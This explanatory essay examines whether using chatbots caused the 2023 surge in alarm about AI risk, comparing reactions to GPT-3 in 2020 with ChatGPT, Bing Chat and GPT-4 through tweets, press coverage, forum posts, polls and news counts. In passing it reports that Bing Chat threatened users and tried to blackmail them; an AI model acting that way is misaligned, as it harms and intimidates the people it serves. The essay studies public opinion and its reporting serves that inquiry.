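# Why GPT-3's release in 2020 did not set off the alarm about AI risk that followed in 2023

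## How can GPT-3 test the idea that using chatbots caused the alarm of 2023?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that writes text, made by the American company OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers described it in a paper in May 2020, and from June the company let a limited number of outsiders use it. Public worry about catastrophe from AI did not visibly surge afterward. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that people could use free on the web. During 2023 the idea that AI might kill very large numbers of people, or permanently escape human control, spread from a small circle of researchers to newspapers and legislatures.

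A common explanation is that concern about AI risk rose in 2023 because ordinary people had used a capable chatbot themselves. GPT-3 offers a way to check this hands-on explanation, since some people used a capable system more than two years before nearly everyone else did. The test is whether those early users became alarmed.

### The models and their release dates

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In a 2023 podcast interview with the World Economic Forum, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of a model supplying "birthday" after "happy". Training means adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions are good. A model that can predict the next word can also write, one word at a time. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as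 many as any earlier comparable model, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced it.

Users gave GPT-3 a task by typing an instruction, sometimes with worked examples, and the model continued the pattern without retraining. It could translate, add three-digit numbers and write news articles that readers had trouble telling from human ones. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, Brown and colleagues found that it answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples in the prompt. So what GPT-3 could do depended partly on the user's skill at writing prompts.

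The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, meaning that it was trained only to predict text. A base model continues a document and has no particular tendency to answer requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which describes a way to address this problem, includes an example. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 responded with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. That response is useless as an answer, though it would be a sensible way to continue a list of homework topics. In assistant training, people write good answers and rank the model's attempts, and further training on that material makes the model respond to requests helpfully. OpenAI called the GPT-3 models it trained this way InstructGPT.

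Before ChatGPT, outsiders used these models mainly through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that let a developer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) called it a "text in, text out" interface. People with an account could also use the Playground, a web page where the model continued whatever they typed.

The releases came in this order:

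- 28 May 2020: Brown and colleagues published the GPT-3 paper.
- 11 June 2020: OpenAI opened the API as a private beta, a trial for applicants it had approved.
- 18 November 2021: OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries (open sign-up, for short).
- 27 January 2022: OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on the API.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", running on a model from the improved GPT-3.5 family.
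- 7 February 2023: Microsoft (2023) launched a chatbot inside its Bing search engine, usually known as Bing Chat, in a limited preview with a waiting list.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, which Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, called a "much anticipated update" to the technology behind ChatGPT.

### Who holds the hands-on explanation

Russell comes close to this idea. He told the World Economic Forum that the world was "paying attention in a way that it never has before" because hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT and got a taste of what real AI would be like. Shivon Zilis, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Toronto conference in June 2023 that the chatbot had such an impact because anyone with a computer could use it without expert knowledge. She added that this wide access had an "unnerving" effect on many people, according to The Canadian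 Press' *ChatGPT transformative because it was widely accessible* (2023). Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called ChatGPT "the point when AI came into the public consciousness" in Financial Advisor's *The year ChatGPT changed almost everything*.

The argument that machines cleverer than people might be hard to control is abstract, and for decades most people could dismiss it as science fiction. On this view, someone who has watched a program find the bug in their code no longer has to take it on trust that machines can do such things, and may start to wonder what the next version will be able to do.

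OpenAI has argued for something similar to this view, though not quite that people are persuaded by seeing AI for themselves. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a company statement from early 2023, argues for releasing ever stronger systems in steps, so that people can "personally experience the benefits and downsides" and governments have time to regulate. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told ABC News much the same that March. NBC Boston quoted him as saying that people need time "to get used to this technology", and Fortune (2025) reported that he was still asking for time to adapt on a television talk show in December 2025. This argument for a release policy contains no claim that ChatGPT frightened its users, and getting used to something normally makes it less frightening.

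The policy shares a premise with the hands-on explanation: using AI teaches people something that reading about it does not. The policy also predates ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, already sees it in the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it named GPT-3 among the earlier deployments it had learned from. If each deployment educates the people who take part in it, GPT-3's deployment should have educated some people too.

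### The rival explanation

Perhaps people were alarmed by what experts and the press said, and their own chats with a machine had little to do with it. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues this most combatively in *2023*, an essay for Techdirt. She blames news outlets competing for ever more outlandish headlines, two open letters about the dangers of AI, and a network of campaigners backed by half a billion dollars of philanthropic money. Less combative writers have also noticed the change in public talk about AI. In a June 2023 article excerpted by The Living Library, Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* wrote that once-extreme views about AI had become "mainstream talking points".

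Weiss-Blatt's chronology counts less against the hands-on explanation than her conclusion does. Her turning point is a *New York Times* column in which Kevin Roose published his disturbing conversation with Bing Chat. Microsoft's chief technology officer later called the column one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. It is hard to say whether this counts as use or as press coverage, since Roose used the chatbot but his many readers only read about it. A good deal of what people knew about chatbots in early 2023 probably reached them second-hand, as this did.

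### Attention, general worry and catastrophic concern

"Alarm" covers several states of mind that don't always rise and fall together. Attention is how much people notice AI, search for it and talk about it. General worry is unease about AI for any reason, including lost jobs, biased decisions and cheating at school. Catastrophic concern is the belief that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A student who has ChatGPT write her essays gives it plenty of attention but may not worry about it. An illustrator who fears that image generators will reduce his income can still think talk of extinction is silly.

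The early coverage of ChatGPT shows that people could use a chatbot without becoming alarmed about AI risk. Weiss-Blatt notes that the first news articles dealt with copyright and with students cheating, and she dates the extinction headlines to 2023. An *MIT Technology Review* newsletter that OODA Loop quoted described the conversation going from funny sea shanties to human extinction "in just six months". Bing Chat drew enormous attention by threatening people, yet the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that it had tried to blackmail its users and "everyone laughed that off". Alexander was discussing the hope that a scary but survivable incident would prompt a serious response, and he doubted that anyone should plan around that hope.

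Of the people quoted in favour of the hands-on explanation, Russell and Luccioni were explaining the attention AI received, and Zilis's "unnerving" expresses general worry at most. None of them claimed in these remarks that using ChatGPT made people fear a catastrophe, so that claim needs its own evidence. Counts of searches or news articles can't provide it, and neither can a poll that asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI. A poll would have to ask about extinction, loss of control or something equally grave.

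### What GPT-3's users should have shown

If using a chatbot is enough to cause alarm, the people who used GPT-3 should have become alarmed. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers around the world were building on GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Even if there had been 50,000 of them, all American and all alarmed, they would have made up about one American adult in 5,000, too few for a national poll to detect. Calm polls in 2020 are therefore no evidence against the idea that use causes alarm, and the test has to rely on what the users themselves wrote and did.

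GPT-3's early users were also an unrepresentative sample. They had asked for access, many of them in order to build a product, and people who seek out a technology tend to like it. OpenAI did report that many had no traditional background in AI or software engineering, which makes the sample slightly less skewed. A much larger group encountered GPT-3 without knowing it. By March 2021, more than 300 applications ran on the model, and it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, some of them in products such as customer-feedback summaries. Someone reading a summary of customer complaints has little reason to think about machine intelligence, so the hands-on explanation has to be limited to people who knew they were using the model.

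The idea that using chatbots caused the alarm has more than one version. The strongest is that anyone who knowingly tries a capable language model comes away worried. GPT-3 is a direct test of this version, because if it were true, people who tried GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 would have come away worried.

Another version of the idea is that chatbots cause alarm only once their use is widespread, when people's colleagues and children use them too and they become a subject of ordinary conversation. ChatGPT had over a million users by 4 December 2022, according to BOOM's *Chatbots Could Be Used For Large-Scale Disinformation*, and analysts cited in Ipsos' *Gen AI goes mainstream* put the number at 100 million within two months. GPT-3 never came near those numbers, so the lack of alarm in 2020 is fully consistent with this version and does little to test it.

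Another version of the idea is that using a chatbot causes alarm only if the product is easy to use. A beginner who asked GPT-3 about the moon landing in the Playground and got back a list of homework topics had little reason to be awed. If ease of use matters and the size of the audience doesn't, even people with full access in 2020 should have stayed mostly calm, and the first ChatGPT users should have reacted within days.

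The remaining version is that worry sets in only once a model's output passes some threshold of competence. Concern should then have jumped after Bing Chat, whose model Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT, and again after GPT-4. But *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch announcement, says that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation, and on ChatGPT only paying subscribers got the new model. A commenter under *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, reasoned along these lines that if OpenAI had held back, some later release would have scared the public at about the same level of ability. In that case, ChatGPT determined little more than when the alarm came.

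The table sets out what each version implies for concern about AI risk, with the rival explanation in the last row.

| Explanation | Summer 2020 | Open sign-up, November 2021 | December 2022 | Spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use is enough | Worried GPT-3 users | More of them, still too few for polls | Sharp rise | Rise continues with each new user |
| Use must be widespread | No change | No change | Rise begins and follows the number of users | Rise continues, no jump at GPT-4 |
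| The product must be easy to use | Little, even among users | Little | Immediate rise among those who try it | Rise continues as more people try it, no jump at GPT-4 |
| The model must be good enough | No change | No change | Depends on whether GPT-3.5 passes the threshold | Jump after Bing Chat and GPT-4, first among their users |
| People follow experts and the press | No change without prominent warnings | No change | Much attention, little catastrophic concern | Rise after the warnings, among non-users too |

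If GPT-3's users were calm in 2020, that would be strong evidence against the boldest version of the idea. It wouldn't help us choose among the other four rows of the table, because it fits what the 2020 column lists for each of them equally well.

Too much changed between 2020 and 2023 for a direct comparison, so the test has to use the later releases. ChatGPT alone made the model free to use, put it on a new kind of page and brought it a vastly larger audience, all on the same day. In 2020, the pandemic also competed for news coverage. The steps in between changed fewer things at a time. Open sign-up in November 2021 widened access and left the Playground and the models roughly as they were, although newcomers could already choose a model that followed instructions, because the InstructGPT models had been in beta on the API for months. The switch of January 2022 then changed the default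 model while users kept typing into the same page. ChatGPT's underlying model finished training early in 2022, months before the public saw the chat page. GPT-4 comes nearest to a change in ability alone, since subscribers met it on a page they already knew. But the first of the open letters, which called for a six-month pause in training stronger systems, appeared on 22 March 2023 by Weiss-Blatt's dating, only eight days after GPT-4, so a poll taken in April cannot be used to separate their effects.

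## How did people react to GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021?

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 with no press campaign. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern complained that the announcement seemed to have sunk "almost without a trace". Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled "much scoffing" at the waste of training a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 for a moderate rise in test scores.

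People took notice of GPT-3 in July 2020, after OpenAI had let some outsiders try it. The model hadn't changed since the paper came out in May, so the delay is decent evidence that access draws attention that a research paper doesn't. It isn't evidence that access causes alarm. Most of what people posted and published that summer was cheerful, or expressed worry about problems less serious than catastrophe.

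### The demonstrations on Twitter

In mid-July 2020, OpenAI was giving applicants access to GPT-3 a few at a time, and they posted what they made with it. Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, tweeted that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future". *MIT Technology Review* opened its article of 20 July, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, with that tweet. The artist Mario Klingemann gave the model a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and the model wrote a story about Londoners' devotion to Twitter. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, typed descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon", and GPT-3 wrote the code for the page. John Carmack, a pioneer of 3D graphics in video games, wrote that GPT-3's ability to write code caused "a slight shiver".

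Slator's *GPT-3 Language Model and Implications for the Translation Industry* mentions thousands of tweets by excited users, whom *Wired*, as quoted there, describes as "tech-savvy but not AI experts". They resemble the public that later used ChatGPT more than a group of researchers would, but still not closely.

On 19 July 2020 Sam Altman tweeted, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He added that the model had serious weaknesses, made silly mistakes and was "just a very early glimpse" of what AI would do.

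Testers posted their best GPT-3 results and threw away the rest, so the model looked better on Twitter than it did to the people using it. Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, estimated that 30 to 40% of the joke tweets he generated with GPT-3 were usable. That was well above GPT-2's 5 to 10%, but most were still unusable.

The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) describes a young programmer who had GPT-3 write a paragraph on creativity in the manner of the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman. Kaufman saw it on Twitter and called it "crazy accurate", but he was much less impressed after chatting with the imitation himself. This is some evidence against the hands-on explanation, because a closer look at GPT-3 could leave people with a lower opinion of it.

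### The press

The press covered GPT-3 heavily. Robert Dale wrote in *GPT-3* (2020), a column on the language-technology industry, that it got far more coverage than a technical advance in language processing normally would. He judged it the most significant AI news of the year by volume of coverage. Some of the headlines he collected could have run in 2023. The BBC asked "Have we seen our future?", *The New York Times* called machines "terrifyingly good" at writing, and *The Telegraph* told its readers to be "very worried" about AI-generated text.

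Dale also read the articles themselves and found them less sensational than their headlines. Reporters generally admired GPT-3 but explained why nobody should be too impressed. Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020) praised its poetry and code, then warned that the model lost track of its argument after a few paragraphs. In *Vox*, Kelsey Piper wrote that GPT-3 could answer medical questions correctly and explain its answers, though readers shouldn't trust all of them. Dale thought even this was too generous, because a reader who can't tell the wrong answers from the right ones shouldn't trust any of them.

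*The Guardian* came closest to raising human extinction with a general audience. On 8 September 2020 it published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The editors had asked GPT-3 to convince readers that robots come in peace. The essay, which Laura Smith later quoted in *California Magazine*, mentions Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race and says that AI "will not destroy humans".

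Readers left more than a thousand comments, many of them about the headline, which asked whether AI scared them. Critics in the technology press were mainly annoyed that the newspaper's editing had made GPT-3 look cleverer than it was. GPT-3 had produced eight essays, and the newspaper's staff had picked the best parts of each, which they disclosed in a note at the bottom. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) appeared the same day, and Dale called the newspaper's defence of its editing "more than just a little disingenuous".

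### How much attention GPT-3 got

Two studies of Twitter allow a rough comparison with 2023. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) uses English tweets that named particular AI tools, up to 26 March 2023. It excludes retweets, tweets from accounts that looked automated, and tweets from before a tool's release. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same method in 14 languages, up to 2 May 2023. The daily averages in the table are the studies' totals divided by the number of days since each release.

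| Name in the tweet | English tweets (Miyazaki and colleagues) | Average per day | Tweets in 14 languages (Murayama and colleagues) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, from 11 June 2020 | 237,190 | 230 | 371,047 | 350 |
| ChatGPT, from 30 November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 15,000 | 4,376,767 | 29,000 |
| GPT-4, from 14 March 2023 | 245,174 | 20,000 | 452,793 | 9,000 |

On these figures, people tweeted about ChatGPT roughly 65 times as often as about GPT-3 in English, and roughly 80 times as often across the 14 languages. They posted more English tweets about GPT-4 in its first 12 days than they had about GPT-3 in almost three years.

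The ratios exaggerate the difference between the launches, because talk about a new model comes in a burst and then dies down. In the table, GPT-4 averaged 20,000 English tweets a day at first, but only 9,000 in all 14 languages over seven weeks. GPT-3's average covers 33 months, most of them uneventful, so the rate in July 2020 was surely well above 230 a day. But the ratios also understate the difference in one way, because GPT-3's count includes nearly four months after ChatGPT came out, when anyone explaining the new chatbot had reason to mention the older model. Many of the 237,190 tweets probably date from those months, which would put the average before ChatGPT below 230 a day.

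An assumption that is generous to GPT-3 avoids both problems. Suppose people had posted all the GPT-3 tweets within 116 days of its release, which is how long ChatGPT had been out when the English count ended. GPT-3 would then have had about 2,000 tweets a day, and ChatGPT would still have had seven times as many.

Murayama and colleagues also charted how positive or negative the tweets were over time, but they started in October 2022 because there were too few earlier tweets in some languages to show a reliable trend. GPT-3 was big news for people who followed technology, mostly in English, and many other people could easily have missed it.

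### What people worried about

Most critics objected to things GPT-3 could already do. On the day the API opened, Anima Anandkumar, a director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, tweeted that OpenAI was "tone deaf" to launch it during the Black Lives Matter protests. According to Slator, she cited research on offensive stereotypes in GPT-2's output and partly blamed training on text from Reddit. Jerome Pesenti, who led Facebook's AI lab, called GPT-3 "unsafe" because it produced sexist and racist text about women, Black people, Jews and the Holocaust.

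The best-known academic criticism followed in March 2021, when the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot is a program that strings words together by probability with no grasp of what they mean. They objected to the energy that large models consume and the prejudice in text taken from the internet, and they warned that readers easily mistake fluency for understanding. They did not list human extinction among the dangers. The paper was in the news before it was published because Gebru had left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over it.

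Disinformation was the other common worry, and people could cite examples. At the end of July 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, published several blog posts that GPT-3 had written. The New York Times reported that 26,000 people read them, 60 subscribed, and only a few suspected that a machine had written them. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a site where programmers vote on articles. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University finished six months of experiments with GPT-3 as a propaganda tool. Wired's *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now—and Dupe Human Readers* reported that the model was no match for the best Russian operatives but could amplify kinds of deception that are especially hard to spot.

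Some people expressed fear for their jobs. Manjoo, in *Artificial intelligence*, a column for *The New York Times*, wrote that GPT-3's imitation of human writing "sometimes gave me chills", and imagined being replaced by a machine. Jordan Singer, a product designer, had wondered whether GPT-3 could do his work. When he tried it on smartphone apps, its code usually did what he wanted after a tweak or two. *GPT-3 AI language tool calls for cautious optimism* (2020), a September briefing, lists biased models, slow progress in making AI explainable, and the risk that embarrassing failures would lead to cuts in public research funding. This last concern is almost the opposite of the fear that AI will become too powerful.

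Critics also complained that GPT-3 had no mind at all. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two longstanding critics of such systems, called it "a fluent spouter of bullshit". Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told The New York Times that the model was articulate but did not think in advance and "does not really have a goal". The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell compared the excitement to the reception of Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s that some users believed to be intelligent and sympathetic (Simonite, 2020, *Did a Person Write This Headline?*).

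The classic argument that people could lose control of an AI assumes a system that pursues aims and plans ahead, and Riedl's complaint to a reporter was that GPT-3 did neither. Anyone who believed him could worry about spam and bigotry without fearing for humanity. Dale noticed that commentators in 2020 sometimes worried about humanity's future, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, now seemed to be in sight. But they generally ended by recognising that "we’re still a long way from Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

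### Had OpenAI cried wolf over GPT-2?

People may have been less willing to take alarm about GPT-3 seriously because OpenAI had already warned them about GPT-2. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full model, citing "malicious applications of the technology". Many people called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a small version with 124 million parameters immediately, followed by larger ones in May and August. When it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November, it said it had seen no evidence of misuse so far.

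Some prominent commentators, though, approved of OpenAI's precautions with GPT-3, which people who reacted that way should have sneered at. Manjoo praised the company for letting in only a few users and vetting each application. Allison Koenecke, a Stanford researcher who studies bias in AI, said that OpenAI was "doing the right thing" by not just releasing the model. Dale thought that the talk of danger had first drawn the mainstream press to GPT-2 in 2019.

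The warning about GPT-2 also concerned deceptive, biased and abusive text. Even if it had made everyone cynical about OpenAI, there was no prominent warning of catastrophe in the summer of 2020 for them to dismiss, and Altman was telling people to expect less of GPT-3. The GPT-2 episode therefore does little to explain why people were calm in 2020. It may have made some people slower to believe what they heard in 2023, but that is a guess.

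### The people GPT-3 did alarm

GPT-3 did alarm some people. Nearly all of those who left a record of their alarm already followed AI forecasting or the debate about AI risk, and many of them wrote on LessWrong, a web forum where people regularly discussed both.

Gwern gave the fullest reasons. According to the scaling hypothesis, intelligence needs no special design, and a simple neural network such as GPT-3 keeps becoming more intelligent as its makers enlarge it and train it on more data with more computing power. Many researchers expected the gains from size to shrink. Gwern, too, had suspected that they would be shrinking by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not started to shrink with GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

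The usual measure is the model's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Gwern used a formula that fits OpenAI's results:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the amount of computing used in the training run, measured in days of work by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of about 1.73. With a thousand times more computing, the formula gives a loss of about 1.24, which is about 28% lower. The formula does not show what a model with that loss would be able to do. Gwern asked what such a model would gain and answered "I don't know". He then asked whether anybody knew and answered "Not that I know of".

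Gwern found GPT-3 "scary" because it had cost only a few million dollars, used a design from 2018 and what Gwern considered the crudest possible training, and showed no sign of reaching a limit. Gwern thought its failures mattered much less than the trend, though a newspaper reader who saw it fail at common sense could reasonably conclude that AI had a long way to go.

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, a LessWrong post of 27 July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, worried about what GPT-3 might set off in the next few months. An overhang is a period in which people could already build a transformative AI but haven't noticed that they can. Jones feared that GPT-3 would make Google, Facebook and others notice, and that they would start projects 100 times larger. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $15 million including salaries, and the largest technology companies each spent about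 $20 billion a year on research and development, so they could easily afford a billion-dollar model. The technology news site Slashdot picked up the post the next day.

Other readers were shaken by GPT-3 without needing to use it themselves. Below *GPT-3 Fiction Samples*, a LessWrong post about samples Gwern had generated, one commenter went from a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. Another described a surge of panic that the end times might be "right around the corner", then decided that the panic was mostly unwarranted because GPT-3 was about what one should have expected after GPT-2. A third was struck by Harry Potter parodies in the styles of different authors, which seemed to require some kind of reasoning.

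In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, posted on 18 August, Alex Irpan (2020), a machine-learning researcher interested in robots, moved up a forecast for AGI, defined as a system that equals or beats people at nearly all economically valuable work. In 2015 Irpan had given AGI a 10% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. The new forecast was 10% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. One reason was a growing belief that computing power accounts for more of the progress in AI than clever ideas do. But Irpan had settled on the new forecast before people started playing with GPT-3, which only prompted the post. Like Riedl, Irpan described GPT-3 as a next-word predictor with no intent or agency.

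People could expect AGI sooner because of GPT-3 without being alarmed. *GPT-3, etc*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces a letter from a reader who had expected AGI in 20 to 50 years. After seeing conversations that other people had with GPT-3 through a text adventure game, the reader could imagine textbooks giving 2020 or 2021 as the year when a preliminary AGI emerged. The reader sounds excited and doesn't mention danger. The blogger who published the letter had no opinion yet.

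Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, suggest that any effect was temporary. One question there asks when the first AGI will become publicly known, although its criteria are a handful of tests that fall well short of doing all human work. Forecasters looking back in 2022 recalled that the community's estimate was 2032 between August and November 2020. By October 2021 it had moved to 2047. The 2032 estimate is consistent with the excitement over GPT-3, but the estimate from before May 2020 would be needed to judge whether GPT-3 was the cause.

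Not everyone who knew a lot about language models was alarmed. nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, a post from the week the paper came out, called it disappointing. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 who ran a blogging bot on it, and saw GPT-3 as "just a bigger GPT-2". He disagreed with Gwern mainly about what happens when people put worked examples in the prompt. Gwern believed that GPT-3 had learned how to learn, and could pick up a new task from a few examples. nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI had shown the model 50 solved sums before asking it to add, and questioned what the fiftieth could teach it that the first 49 had not. Perhaps GPT-3 could already add, and the examples only showed it that addition was the task. If so, it was a much smaller step towards general intelligence.

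In a later review, nostalgebraist stood by most of this but withdrew the gibe that the paper was about the least interesting of its kind imaginable. The release of the API "blindsided me", nostalgebraist admitted, having assumed that nobody would want to use a model through prompts in practice. Gwern and nostalgebraist had both spent a great deal of time with language models, but they disagreed about what a larger one meant, and only Gwern's view made GPT-3 frightening.

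Even on LessWrong, few people acted on their alarm. Nine months after posting *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" in the comments, since the giant projects had not appeared. Jones had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, but knew of no one else who had, even among people who seemed primed to do so. Some of those who were worried also had a reason to keep quiet. When Gwern explained in the same comments why Google had fallen behind OpenAI, another reader doubted that the explanation should get much attention, since it amounted to "a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete". A member who picked Jones's post for promotion on the site had hesitated, fearing that it might encourage AI companies to scale up their models without concern for safety.

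## What rose in 2023, and when did it start to rise?

The possible causes of the alarm in 2023 arrived one after another, so knowing when it began helps narrow them down. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the first open letter eight days later. If a measure of concern rose before the middle of March, neither GPT-4 nor the letter can have caused that rise. If it was still flat at the end of January, when ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users, ChatGPT alone was probably not enough to raise it.

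News articles are dated, so attention can be tracked month by month. The surveys of worry weren't planned with this question in mind, and the gaps between them range from seven months to eight years.

### Opinion before ChatGPT

The ideal evidence of GPT-3's effect would be a survey that asked comparable people the same question just before and just after June 2020, when OpenAI first let outsiders use the model. No such survey seems to exist. Our World in Data, a research site that charts long-run trends, calls comparable opinion data on AI "rare", and the YouGov series it charts on Americans' worry about automation starts in January 2021, half a year too late. In Britain, the government's business department, then called BEIS, changed how it collected survey answers in autumn 2021. BEIS (2022) warns against comparing results from before and after that change, so the survey can't show how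 opinion changed between 2020 and 2023.

The best-timed survey is *MeMo:KI*, a repeated survey of German opinion on AI that the Center for Advanced Internet Studies began in May 2020, only weeks before GPT-3's release. *MeMo:KI-Studie zur Akzeptanz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* reported in November 2020 that few people feared losing their jobs to AI. That finding doesn't show whether people feared extinction.

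*World Risk Poll 2021* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2022) has the closest thing to a comparison of opinion before and after GPT-3's release. The polling company Gallup, working for the foundation, a British safety charity, asked people whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In the countries that took part in both 2019 and 2021, the share expecting mostly harm went from 30% to 28%. Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". The 2019 round reached 154,195 people in 142 countries (Oxford Internet Institute, 2020), and the 2021 round reached 125,911 people in 121 countries.

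So worldwide opinion of AI did not become more negative between the year before GPT-3 and the year after it. This is little evidence about GPT-3's users, who were far too few to move a global average, but it is stronger evidence against the idea that worry about AI was already rising steadily before 2023. Americans' fear of automation looks just as flat. In Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2020/21 and 2022 Compared*, 27.5% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of computers replacing people in the workforce in the first survey and 27.6% in the second. Fear of "technology that I don't understand" rose from 15.9% to 18.7%, but fear of reptiles rose by nearly as much, so the increase may not be specific to technology.

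Many Americans would endorse the idea of an AI catastrophe on a questionnaire years before they could chat with an AI, so any rise in 2023 started from an already high level. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group has kept up to date since, includes a 2017 online poll of 2,200 people by the company Morning Consult. Half of them agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. In another survey on the list, from 2020 or 2021, 51% believed that humans won't be able to control AI. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, so these figures probably overstate how many had ever thought about the matter.

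### News coverage and searches

German news coverage provides the clearest dates. *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), a chart from Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb), shows the number of articles about AI in the country's 34 leading print and online news outlets.

| Period | Articles about AI per month |
|---|---|
| 2020 (average) | 108 |
| 2021 (average) | 122 |
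| 2022 (average) | 113 |
| January 2023 | 365 |
| February 2023 | 552 |
| March 2023 | 500 |
| April 2023 | 576 |
| May 2023 | 674 |

GPT-3 made no visible difference to these yearly averages, although a burst of a few weeks could be too short to show up in them. By January 2023, coverage had more than tripled. By February, it had risen nearly four-fifths of the way from the 2022 average to the May figure. It dipped in March, when GPT-4 was released and the first open letter was published. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for most of this rise, and Bing Chat perhaps contributed in February.

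Readers noticed the change less than the counts might suggest. The Lamarr Institute's *(No) opinion on Artificial Intelligence?* describes monthly surveys of 1,000 German adults. The share who came across an item about AI at least once a week rose from 30.8% in December 2022 to 35.5% in January 2023, which is only slightly more than chance could explain with samples of that size.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found a similar surge in English-language news. The study covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI, collected through Google from 18 of the most visited free news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). The articles run from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, half a year on each side of ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The true increase may be somewhat smaller,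 since Google seems to favour recent pages, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before the launch. But the German count, which covers a fixed set of outlets, also rose about sixfold by May.

These researchers also checked whether the articles had become more frightening. They ran every sentence that mentioned AI through a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that rise may be because the average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, so later articles had more sentences that could receive a danger label. A fairer measure is the share of all labels that had to do with danger, which rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

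Most of the increase in articles with danger language came from an increase in articles about AI. By the study's figures, the sites published about 50 articles a month with danger language before ChatGPT and about 377 after it. If the share of such articles had stayed at its earlier level of 37.7%, there would still have been 317. The typical article about AI changed much less than the number of articles with danger language.

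The kind of danger changed too. Ryazanov and colleagues took 200 sentences about danger from each period, and two people sorted them by hand. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. In many of the other earlier sentences, AI was helping to prevent harm. Much of the increase involved particular misuses such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. That category would include a good deal of talk about extinction, along with other threats.

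The second period ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes the release of GPT-4 and the first open letter. It also includes the second letter, a short statement about the risk of extinction, which came out one day before the period ended. An average over those six months can't show whether the tone changed in December or in April.

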